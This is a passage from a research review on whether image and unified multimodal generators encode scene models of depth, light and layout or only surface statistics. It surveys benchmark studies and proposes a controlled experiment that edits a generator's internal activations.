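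Niu and colleagues found the same pattern with simple reasoning problems, such as drawing "3 − 2" erasers, or drawing the animal that a letter stands for in a made-up code. BAGEL's average score rose from 3% to 51% when it reasoned in writing before drawing. They then trained it on about 5,000 of its own successful pictures, leaving out the reasoning that had produced them. On the easiest arithmetic problems, its score without written reasoning rose from 7% to 29%. The gap between understanding and generation therefore comes at least partly from how developers train these models, and more training can reduce it.

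None of these tests involves depth, layout or light, so a generator could model all three well and still fail them, for example by putting the wrong fruit on a kitchen table.

### Where the information gets lost

Li and colleagues' benchmark points to the same weak link. The open unified models recognised 87% to 97% of its 300 animals, plants and landmarks in photographs. Every generator drew them better from a name than from a description. Qwen-Image, for example, could draw New York's "Charging Bull" when the prompt named the sculpture, but not when the prompt described only its history and location.

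In another case, the prompt described a famous phrase without quoting it. BAGEL's written reasoning identified the phrase as "I Have a Dream", but the words didn't appear in the picture. They did appear when the researchers submitted the expanded prompt from that reasoning as a new request. Failures like this may explain why written reasoning helped BAGEL with counting and layout in this benchmark but not with text.

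Li and colleagues propose three causes:

- The reasoning stays in the language part of the model, and the image part doesn't follow it.
- The connection between the two parts is too narrow, so details get lost on the way.
- The training data pair finished captions with finished pictures and rarely show the steps in between.

The narrow connection can't be the whole explanation. BAGEL has no separate image head, yet it had the same problem. BLIP3-o has to pass everything through its queries, yet without written reasoning it did best at drawing the newly taught facts, though it was among the worst at the small reasoning problems. When Niu and colleagues decoded its queries, the middle ones related to Kaelorix's attributes and the last ones to strawberries, so the queries seem to look up the fact in steps. (With only ten fictional people, the difference between 16% and 6% may be partly luck.)

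### Does drawing help a model to answer?

If the part of a model that generates images has useful information about a scene, drawing a picture could make that information available to the part that answers questions. Wen and colleagues tested this on 3,000 questions with more than 30 models. They compared each unified model with the understanding-only model it was built on, or with the nearest equivalent, and compared answering directly with drawing a helpful picture first.

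Most unified models did worse than their counterparts. OmniGen2, for example, scored 32.0% when it answered directly, while the model it was built on scored 34.5%. Drawing before answering usually lowered scores. Ovis-U1's score fell from 32% to 24%, probably because errors in a model's drawing lead to errors in its answer.

The exceptions are mostly spatial. On questions that needed several steps of spatial reasoning, six of seven models did better when they drew first. BAGEL's score rose from 2% to 28% on mazes and from 1% to 20% on sliding puzzles, though Ovis-U1's maze score fell from 13% to almost zero. Perhaps BAGEL can keep track of positions when generating images in a way it can't when answering questions. But in these puzzles the models alternated between drawing a state and choosing a move, which also breaks the problem into smaller parts. Comparing the drawings with written notes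 after each move would show how much the drawings themselves contributed.

*Reversing the Flow* (Tong, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from BAGEL across twelve benchmarks when the model edits the picture before answering. BAGEL might sharpen a blurred photograph or extend the scene beyond its edges, and it then answers using both versions. This doesn't really contradict the other study, because people or GPT-4o-mini chose an edit to suit each question. When models made that choice themselves, the edits looked plausible but often didn't show what the question required.

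Ru and colleagues compared the representations on the generating and answering sides of six unified models, without having the models draw anything. They used 2,084 pairs of pictures with one small difference, such as the number of objects or their arrangement. As a control, they changed the same region by an equal amount in pixel values without changing the meaning. Relative to this control, the generating side reacted more strongly than the answering side in every model and for every kind of change. Scrambling the pictures' blocks reduced this advantage, so it depends partly on spatial arrangement.

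They then gave the answering side access to a compressed version of the generating side's representation. In all 15 comparisons, this produced better answers than ordinary further training on the same data, by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. The generating side evidently had information that the answering side lacked, but that information need not describe the scene. A representation that can rebuild a picture has to preserve its details, so even a good copy of the pixels would change when the picture changed slightly.

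### From a gap to "no world model"

The argument that such gaps count against world models goes roughly like this:

1. A system with a world model could use it both to draw a scene and to answer questions about it.
2. This system draws scenes well but answers questions about them badly.
3. It therefore has no world model.

The first premise is false. Stable Diffusion can't answer any question in words, so the gap between its generation and its understanding is as large as possible. Yet changing its activations moves objects in its pictures, which shows that it uses some information about layout. A graphics engine can't answer questions without added code either, even though it has a complete scene file.

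The second premise often fails too. BAGEL and GPT-Image-1 both did better in words than in pictures on knowledge and reasoning, and the models in GIR-Bench recognised landmarks far more reliably than they drew them from descriptions. These benchmarks favour this result because their prompts require thought before drawing. A simple request for a street might reproduce the original paradox.

At least four explanations can account for a gap in which a model draws well and answers badly, and they predict different results:

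| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| No scene state | Probes can't find depth or layout in the activations used for drawing, and edits to those activations don't rearrange the picture |
| A state that only one output path can read | Probes and edits work while the model draws, and its answers improve when the answering path gets access |
| Failure to follow the question format | Clearer instructions or a few examples close the gap |
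| An unequal test | The gap closes when both tasks need the same information and researchers score them in the same way |

Much of the 2023 result for pictures is explained by an unequal test, because different systems did the drawing and the answering. Some newer comparisons are also unequal. In GIR-Bench, BAGEL scores 0.94 for recognition and 0.30 for generation, but the recognition score is the share of correct answers and the generation score measures how similar its pictures are to photographs, so the difference between them is meaningless.

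Misunderstood formats probably explain one of the few large gaps in favour of generation. Wang and colleagues asked models either to remove something from a picture, such as a fruit knife, or to describe how the picture would look without it. OmniGen2 succeeded in 56% of these tasks when it answered with pictures but only 10% when it answered in words. In one published wrong answer, a model described the original picture with the knife still in it, possibly because it missed that the question was about an edited picture. GPT-Image-2's masks similarly improved when the prompt specified the colours, and Vision Banana needed further training before it could give its answers in a measurable form.

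The evidence for information that only one path can use is strongest for facts and simple reasoning. UniSandbox comes closest to a proper test because it confirmed that each model had the fact before looking for it in the pictures. But the information was available in language and didn't reach the pictures, and the paradox requires the opposite. Ru and colleagues' results are in the required direction, from generating to answering, but they don't establish that the extra information is about the scene rather than the pixels.

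None of these studies looked for depth or lighting in a unified model's activations, so they don't show whether such a model has a scene state. But a gap between generation and understanding does count against the model meeting the criterion of supporting novel inferences. If a model can use depth information to draw a picture but not to answer which of two cars is nearer, it may still represent the scene, but it can't use that representation for much besides drawing.

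## Experiments that separate a world model from surface statistics

An experiment can separate a scene model from surface statistics only if the two explanations predict different results. They predict the same result for a picture of an ordinary street. More useful tests use scenes absent from the training pictures, or change something inside the network, and then check details that nobody specified.

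### When a result counts as evidence

How far a result should change anyone's mind depends on a ratio:

odds after = odds before · P(result | scene model) / P(result | surface statistics)

If a generator is 95% likely to produce a convincing image of a street whether or not it has a scene model, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the image doesn't change the odds that it has one. If a result is 80% likely with a scene model and 20% likely without one, the ratio is 4, and even odds become 4 to 1.

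A model can get a high score even when its ratio is close to 1. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Connect Four board with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, on which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes legal moves on more than 99% of boards, because the columns are almost never full.

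"Surface statistics" must also be defined before the test. A fair rival to a world model has to fit into a network of realistic size and learn from the same pictures, because an unlimited archive of photographs would pass any test of finished pictures. The rival assumed in the table combines familiar patterns and falls back on the closest training examples.

| Test | Prediction of a scene model | Prediction of surface statistics |
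|---|---|---|
| Request an ordinary street | Convincing picture | Convincing picture |
| Show the sun's direction through two different cues | The same shadow either way | A shadow that depends on the cue |
| Teach a small new task that depends on depth | Answers follow depth when textures change | Answers follow texture or place in the picture |
| Request a combination that training left out | About as accurate as for familiar ones | Drift toward the closest familiar one |
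| Request a value outside the training range | Correct if the model has the general rule | Drift toward the training range |
| Change one internal variable | Shadow, occlusion, reflection and second view all change correctly | The object changes, and its effects stay or follow habit |

Passing the test with values outside the training range would be strong evidence of a world model, but failing it would be only weak evidence against one, because a network could represent a scene accurately within the range it has seen and still fail outside it.

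### Treating equivalent situations alike

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model treats a location the same way regardless of the route taken to it, as a model of a place should. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. They then took two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both.

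| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds location | Equivalent routes treated alike | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

All three models score very well in the first two columns, but when the researchers replaced a tenth of the turns with random legal ones, the models trained on shortest paths almost never reached the destination by a valid route. Evidently, a model can lack a usable map even when a linear probe can read the location from it. The model trained on random walks handled detours well, even though it treated equivalent routes alike only half the time. The test of equivalent routes is strict, because the model fails if it allows even one continuation after one route but not the other.

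Vafa and colleagues also checked whether a model distinguishes routes that lead to different places. A model that gave the same answer for every route would pass the first check but fail this one.

Their method covers only worlds with a finite list of states and fixed rules for moving between them, so it needs adapting for pictures. Rewording a prompt would be a poor substitute for a second route to the same state, because the text encoder might turn both wordings into nearly the same numbers. A better test would give the generator two incomplete pictures to fill in. The bright side of a lamp post reveals the sun's direction in one, and the shadow of a roof reveals the same direction in the other. Both contain the same car, with the asphalt around it missing. A generator that works out the sun's direction should draw the car's shadow at the same angle in both.

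The opposite check would use two pictures that differ only in which side of the lamp post is bright, so the shadows should point in different directions. Because completions vary with the starting noise, researchers would have to compare the average shadow angle over perhaps a hundred completions of each picture.

### Extending a small lesson

Another approach is to teach a model something new from a few examples and see how it extends the lesson. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call this an inductive bias probe. (Unlike the probes described so far, it doesn't read activations.) In the simplest version, they give every state of the world a random label, 0 or 1, train the model briefly on some of the labels, and look at its answers for new inputs. After many rounds with different labels, they calculate two scores:

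R = share of same answers for inputs in the same state

D = 1 − share of same answers for inputs in different states

A model that always answers 1 has a perfect R of 1 but a D of 0, so both scores matter. A transformer trained on the board game Othello had an R of 0.70 and a D of 0.62. An untrained transformer, given the same small lessons, had an R of 0.71 and a D of 0.84. Learning to play legal moves had therefore not taught the model to rely on the board itself. The trained model tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves.

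Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' next positions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that summarised these predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, and three didn't contain the distance between the planet and its sun. The same search recovered Newton's law from a control model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method didn't cause the failure.

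Transformers may still be able to learn such a model. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave the network positions as continuous coordinates instead of 7,000 separate bins for each axis, and added noise to past positions during training. A network given only the last two positions encoded the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999 with a linear probe). One given 100 positions encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse instead, and predicted more accurately. Both are reasonable models of an orbit, and a probe for force alone would have underrated the second. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so it is unclear whether either network would have generalized correctly from new training data.

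An image generator could be taught to paint an object red if it is nearer to the viewer than the lamp is, and blue otherwise. Researchers would train it on perhaps 50 such pictures, then test it on the same rooms with different wallpaper and furniture colours, which should not change the answers. They would also test it on pairs of pictures that look almost identical, except that a chair is nearer than the lamp in one and farther away in the other. Repeating this with many different rules would show whether the generator tends to generalise by depth or by appearance. Its results would need to be compared with those of an untrained network, a network that had learned from the same pictures without generating any, and a program with access to the true depths.

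Liu and colleagues' result is a reason to choose the probed variable carefully. A generator might encode the angle of shadows on the ground rather than the sun's position in three dimensions. A probe for the sun's coordinates could then fail even though the generator encodes enough information to draw correct shadows.

### Familiar, recombined and unfamiliar motion

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested video generators on simulated balls, whose correct motion a program can calculate. The generator received the first three frames and continued the video. For a ball rolling at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range, nearly as low as the 0.010 measured on the simulator's own videos. Outside the training range, the same model's error was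 0.427. More training data didn't reliably reduce the error there. A medium-sized model's error fell from 0.433 with 30,000 videos to 0.328 with 300,000, then rose to 0.358 with 3 million.

Kang and colleagues trained a video model on slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4), then showed it balls at speeds in between. The balls tended to speed up or slow down toward the training speeds, although nothing was pushing them. In another experiment, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. When the first frames showed a red square, the model turned it into a ball. This kind of substitution happened in all 1,400 tests, so the model was matching new cases to old ones by colour.

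Results were much better for recombination. The researchers built each scene from a red ball and four of eight kinds of objects, which gives 70 combinations. People judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

| Combinations in training | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

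Each combination had 100,000 videos, so the amount of data grew along with its variety. Variety seems the more likely cause, because performance on familiar combinations was already good with six.

A version for still pictures could leave a range of sun heights out of the training data. Suppose a generator has seen the sun only below 30 degrees and above 60. A post 1 metre high casts a shadow of at least 1.73 metres in the first range and at most 0.58 metres in the second. With the sun at 45 degrees, the shadow should be 1 metre long. If the generator consistently draws shadows of about 1.7 or 0.6 metres, it is copying the nearest cases. A correct length is weaker evidence that it has learned a general rule, since smoothly blending the two ranges might give nearly the same result. Kang and colleagues found that their models handled values in gaps within the training range much better than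 values outside that range.

Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, came closest to this test. They trained a small diffusion model on 4,000 simple pictures of a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. In each picture, the centre of the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow lie on a straight line. Let l1 be the horizontal distance from the sun to the pole, h1 the sun's height above the top of the pole, h2 the height of the pole and l2 the length of the shadow. The rule is

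l1·h2 = l2·h1

Of 2,000 generated pictures, about 30% were unusable because something was missing, and only one had the sun and the shadow on the same side of the pole. The exact rule held only loosely, with an R² of 0.85. The measuring program got an R² close to 1 on the training pictures, so the errors came from the generator.

Roughly correct shadows don't separate a world model from surface statistics, because the model had never seen a shadow on the wrong side. Its failure to follow the exact rule is evidence against a precise model of light, but not against an approximate one. Han and colleagues also prove that a simple diffusion network can't learn an exact rule of this kind. However, the network in their proof processes each patch of the picture separately, so it can't compare the sun with the shadow. The proof therefore has little bearing on generators with attention layers.

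### Who should judge the pictures?

All these tests need a way to decide whether a picture is right. *PICABench* and many other benchmarks leave that to a model that interprets images. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026) tests such models rather than image generators. Its benchmark has 5,500 pictures made with a graphics program, divided into 500 families of 11. One picture in each family is correct, and each of the other ten breaks a physical rule, for example with a missing reflection, a floating object or a shadow in the wrong direction.

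The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about pictures, to name the violation. They scored it by macro-F1, which is the average of the model's scores on the 11 labels. Each label's score combines the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct and the share of true cases it finds.

| Test pictures | Category score |
|---|---|
| New scenes, familiar violations | 64.0% |
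| New shapes, materials and lighting | 52.4% |
| Violations made by an unfamiliar method | 40.8% |

People scored 82.0% on a sample of the first kind. The last row is the most revealing because the researchers trained LLaVA on one method of producing wrong shadows and tested it on another. A program can move the light or copy in a shadow from another version of the scene. Both methods produce the same physical mistake, but copying may leave a faint edge. LLaVA's score fell by 23 points when the method changed, so it had partly learned to detect the method. Some labels are also hard to tell apart, which lowers the scores in general but doesn't obviously explain the fall.

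Before this training, LLaVA was useless as a judge. It classified almost every picture as a violation, including 98% of the correct ones. Its accuracy on whether a picture broke any rule was still 88%, because ten out of eleven pictures did.

LLaVA-1.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and GPT-5, which *PICABench* uses, may be much more robust. The problem remains because each new generator makes different mistakes, so a judge whose ratings match people's on one generator's shadows may not match them on the next one's. Anyone who uses a judge should recheck it against human ratings for each new generator and include plenty of correct pictures in the check.

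For *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) photographed rooms that contained a real grey ball, covered the ball in each photo with a flat grey circle, and asked 16 image models to paint a matte grey sphere in its place. A program calculated which light direction best explained the shading on the painted sphere and compared it with the direction shown by the real ball. Newer models were no more accurate than older ones. Most models did follow changes in light from place to place within a room, which suggests that they do more than match the sphere to the pixels around it. The method can't measure the strength of the light, because a pale ball in dim light looks like a dark ball in bright light.

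### A decisive experiment

None of these studies combines scenes missing from the training data, a change inside an image generator, and a renderer that supplies the right answer. An experiment that combined all three could work as follows.

A program renders about a million pictures of a room 8 metres deep, with posts, balls and boxes in many positions. The light comes from different directions or, in some pictures, evenly from all sides. Some rooms have a mirror on the back wall, and some have a low board on the floor. One camera looks down the length of the room and another across it from the right. The heights of the objects and cameras vary, so neither an object's size nor its position in the picture is enough to determine its distance. At the speed Esfahani and colleagues report, rendering a million pictures would take about 1,800 hours on one graphics processor, or a day and a half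 on 50.

The training set has deliberate gaps. Posts appear in the far half of the room only from the front camera, in even light, with no mirror and no board. Balls and boxes appear throughout the room in every kind of picture. The generator can therefore learn how mirrors and shadows work in the far half of the room only from balls and boxes. This test goes further than the existing studies of unseen combinations, which mostly varied properties that don't affect each other, such as shape and colour.

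The captions need care. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, found that diffusion models usually failed at new combinations if training captions left out each property 10% of the time. But if the caption gives the post's distance, it will work against any internal change to that distance. The best solution is to train two generators. One gets complete captions with exact numbers, and researchers ask it for the missing combinations directly. The other gets captions that never mention distance, and researchers change its activations:

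1. They run the second generator on rendered pictures of posts with noise added, using only the front camera, even light, and rooms without a mirror or board. They fit a curve through the average activations for each distance.
2. They generate a post 4 metres away in a room with a mirror and light from the left.
3. They repeat the generation with the same caption and noise, but in the early steps they move the activations along the curve from 4 metres to 6.
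4. They measure the new picture and compare it with the renderer's version.

The curve comes from pictures without clear shadows, reflections or obstructions, so the change contains no instructions about any of them.

Suppose the post is 1 metre high and stands 1 metre left of the centre line. The front camera is 1.5 metres above the floor, and an object's size in pixels is 600 times its real size divided by its distance. The light falls from the left at 45 degrees, so the shadow is 1 metre long. When the post is 4 metres from the front camera, its mirror image appears 12 metres away, because the light travels to the back wall and returns. When the post is 6 metres away, its mirror image appears 10 metres away. The side camera is 6 metres from the post in both cases. In scenes with a board, the board is 5 metres from the front camera.

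| What to measure | Post at 4 m | Post at 6 m | Likely result of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the post | 150 pixels | 100 pixels | 100 pixels |
| Length of its shadow | 150 pixels | 100 pixels | 100 pixels |
| Height of its reflection | 50 pixels | 60 pixels | 50 pixels or fewer |
| Post and board | Post covers board | Board covers post | Post still covers board |
| Post from the side camera | Left of centre, 100 pixels high | Right of centre, 100 pixels high | Same place, smaller |

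The reflection is the best single test because it has to grow while the post shrinks. Shadows that shrink along with their posts are a common sight, so a shadow's length is weak evidence, but its direction is still worth checking.

An edit may move the post only part of the way. Researchers should therefore work out from the picture where the post actually ended up, render the room with the post in that place, and use this as the standard for everything else. If the post's base is 180 pixels below the horizon, for example, the post is 600 · 1.5/180 = 5 metres away, and its reflection should be about 55 pixels high. The score for each measured consequence is

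c = change in the generated picture / change in the rendered picture

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no change. If the full edit works but the reflection shrinks in proportion to the post, from 50 pixels to 33, then c = −17/10 = −1.7. For the board, the score is the share of pictures with the right object in front.

Apart from the usual equally large edits in unrelated directions, the experiment needs four controls:

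- *The same edit on balls.* The training set contains balls in every combination, so this shows how well the edit works when nothing is new.
- *A generator trained on a false world.* Its training pictures combine each object with a shadow and reflection from some other position. If the edit still produces correct reflections in this generator, something is wrong with the method.
- *A patch program.* Kamb and Ganguli's theory, applied to the same training pictures, gives a generator without any learned scene state. Researchers can paste a post into a half-noisy picture at 6 metres and let the program finish it, which shows how far patches alone can go.
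- *The same pasted post in the trained generator.* If the generator then draws the right reflection just as often as after the edit, it may be working out the effects from the half-drawn picture rather than from the variable the researchers changed.

Researchers should fix the pass marks in advance. The ones below are only suggestions, but they show how each hypothesis could lose:

| Result for posts in the missing combinations | What it counts against |
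|---|---|
| Reflection and side view score 0.8 to 1.2, the board is right in 90% of pictures, and the controls behave as expected | Surface statistics |
| The post moves, but reflection and side view score below 0.2, although balls pass | A general scene model |
| The same failure for balls as well | Any scene model that uses this variable |
| Reflection and board correct, side view wrong | A model of the whole room, but not a model of one view |
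| The post doesn't move | Neither hypothesis |

The second result would match the case-by-case copying that Kang and colleagues found. Before accepting it, researchers should repeat the training with more kinds of objects, because variety mattered so much in the video study. They should also check whether the generator with complete captions succeeds where the edited one fails. If it does, the edit or the missing caption information is a more likely cause of the failure than the lack of a scene model.

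A clear success would show that learning to denoise flat pictures can produce a usable model of a simple room, but not that a generator trained on billions of photographs has such a model, since photographs vary far more and nobody can list what the photographs leave out. Researchers could then try the same edit on an open generator such as *i1* and check whether the reflection of a post grows as the post moves toward the mirror.
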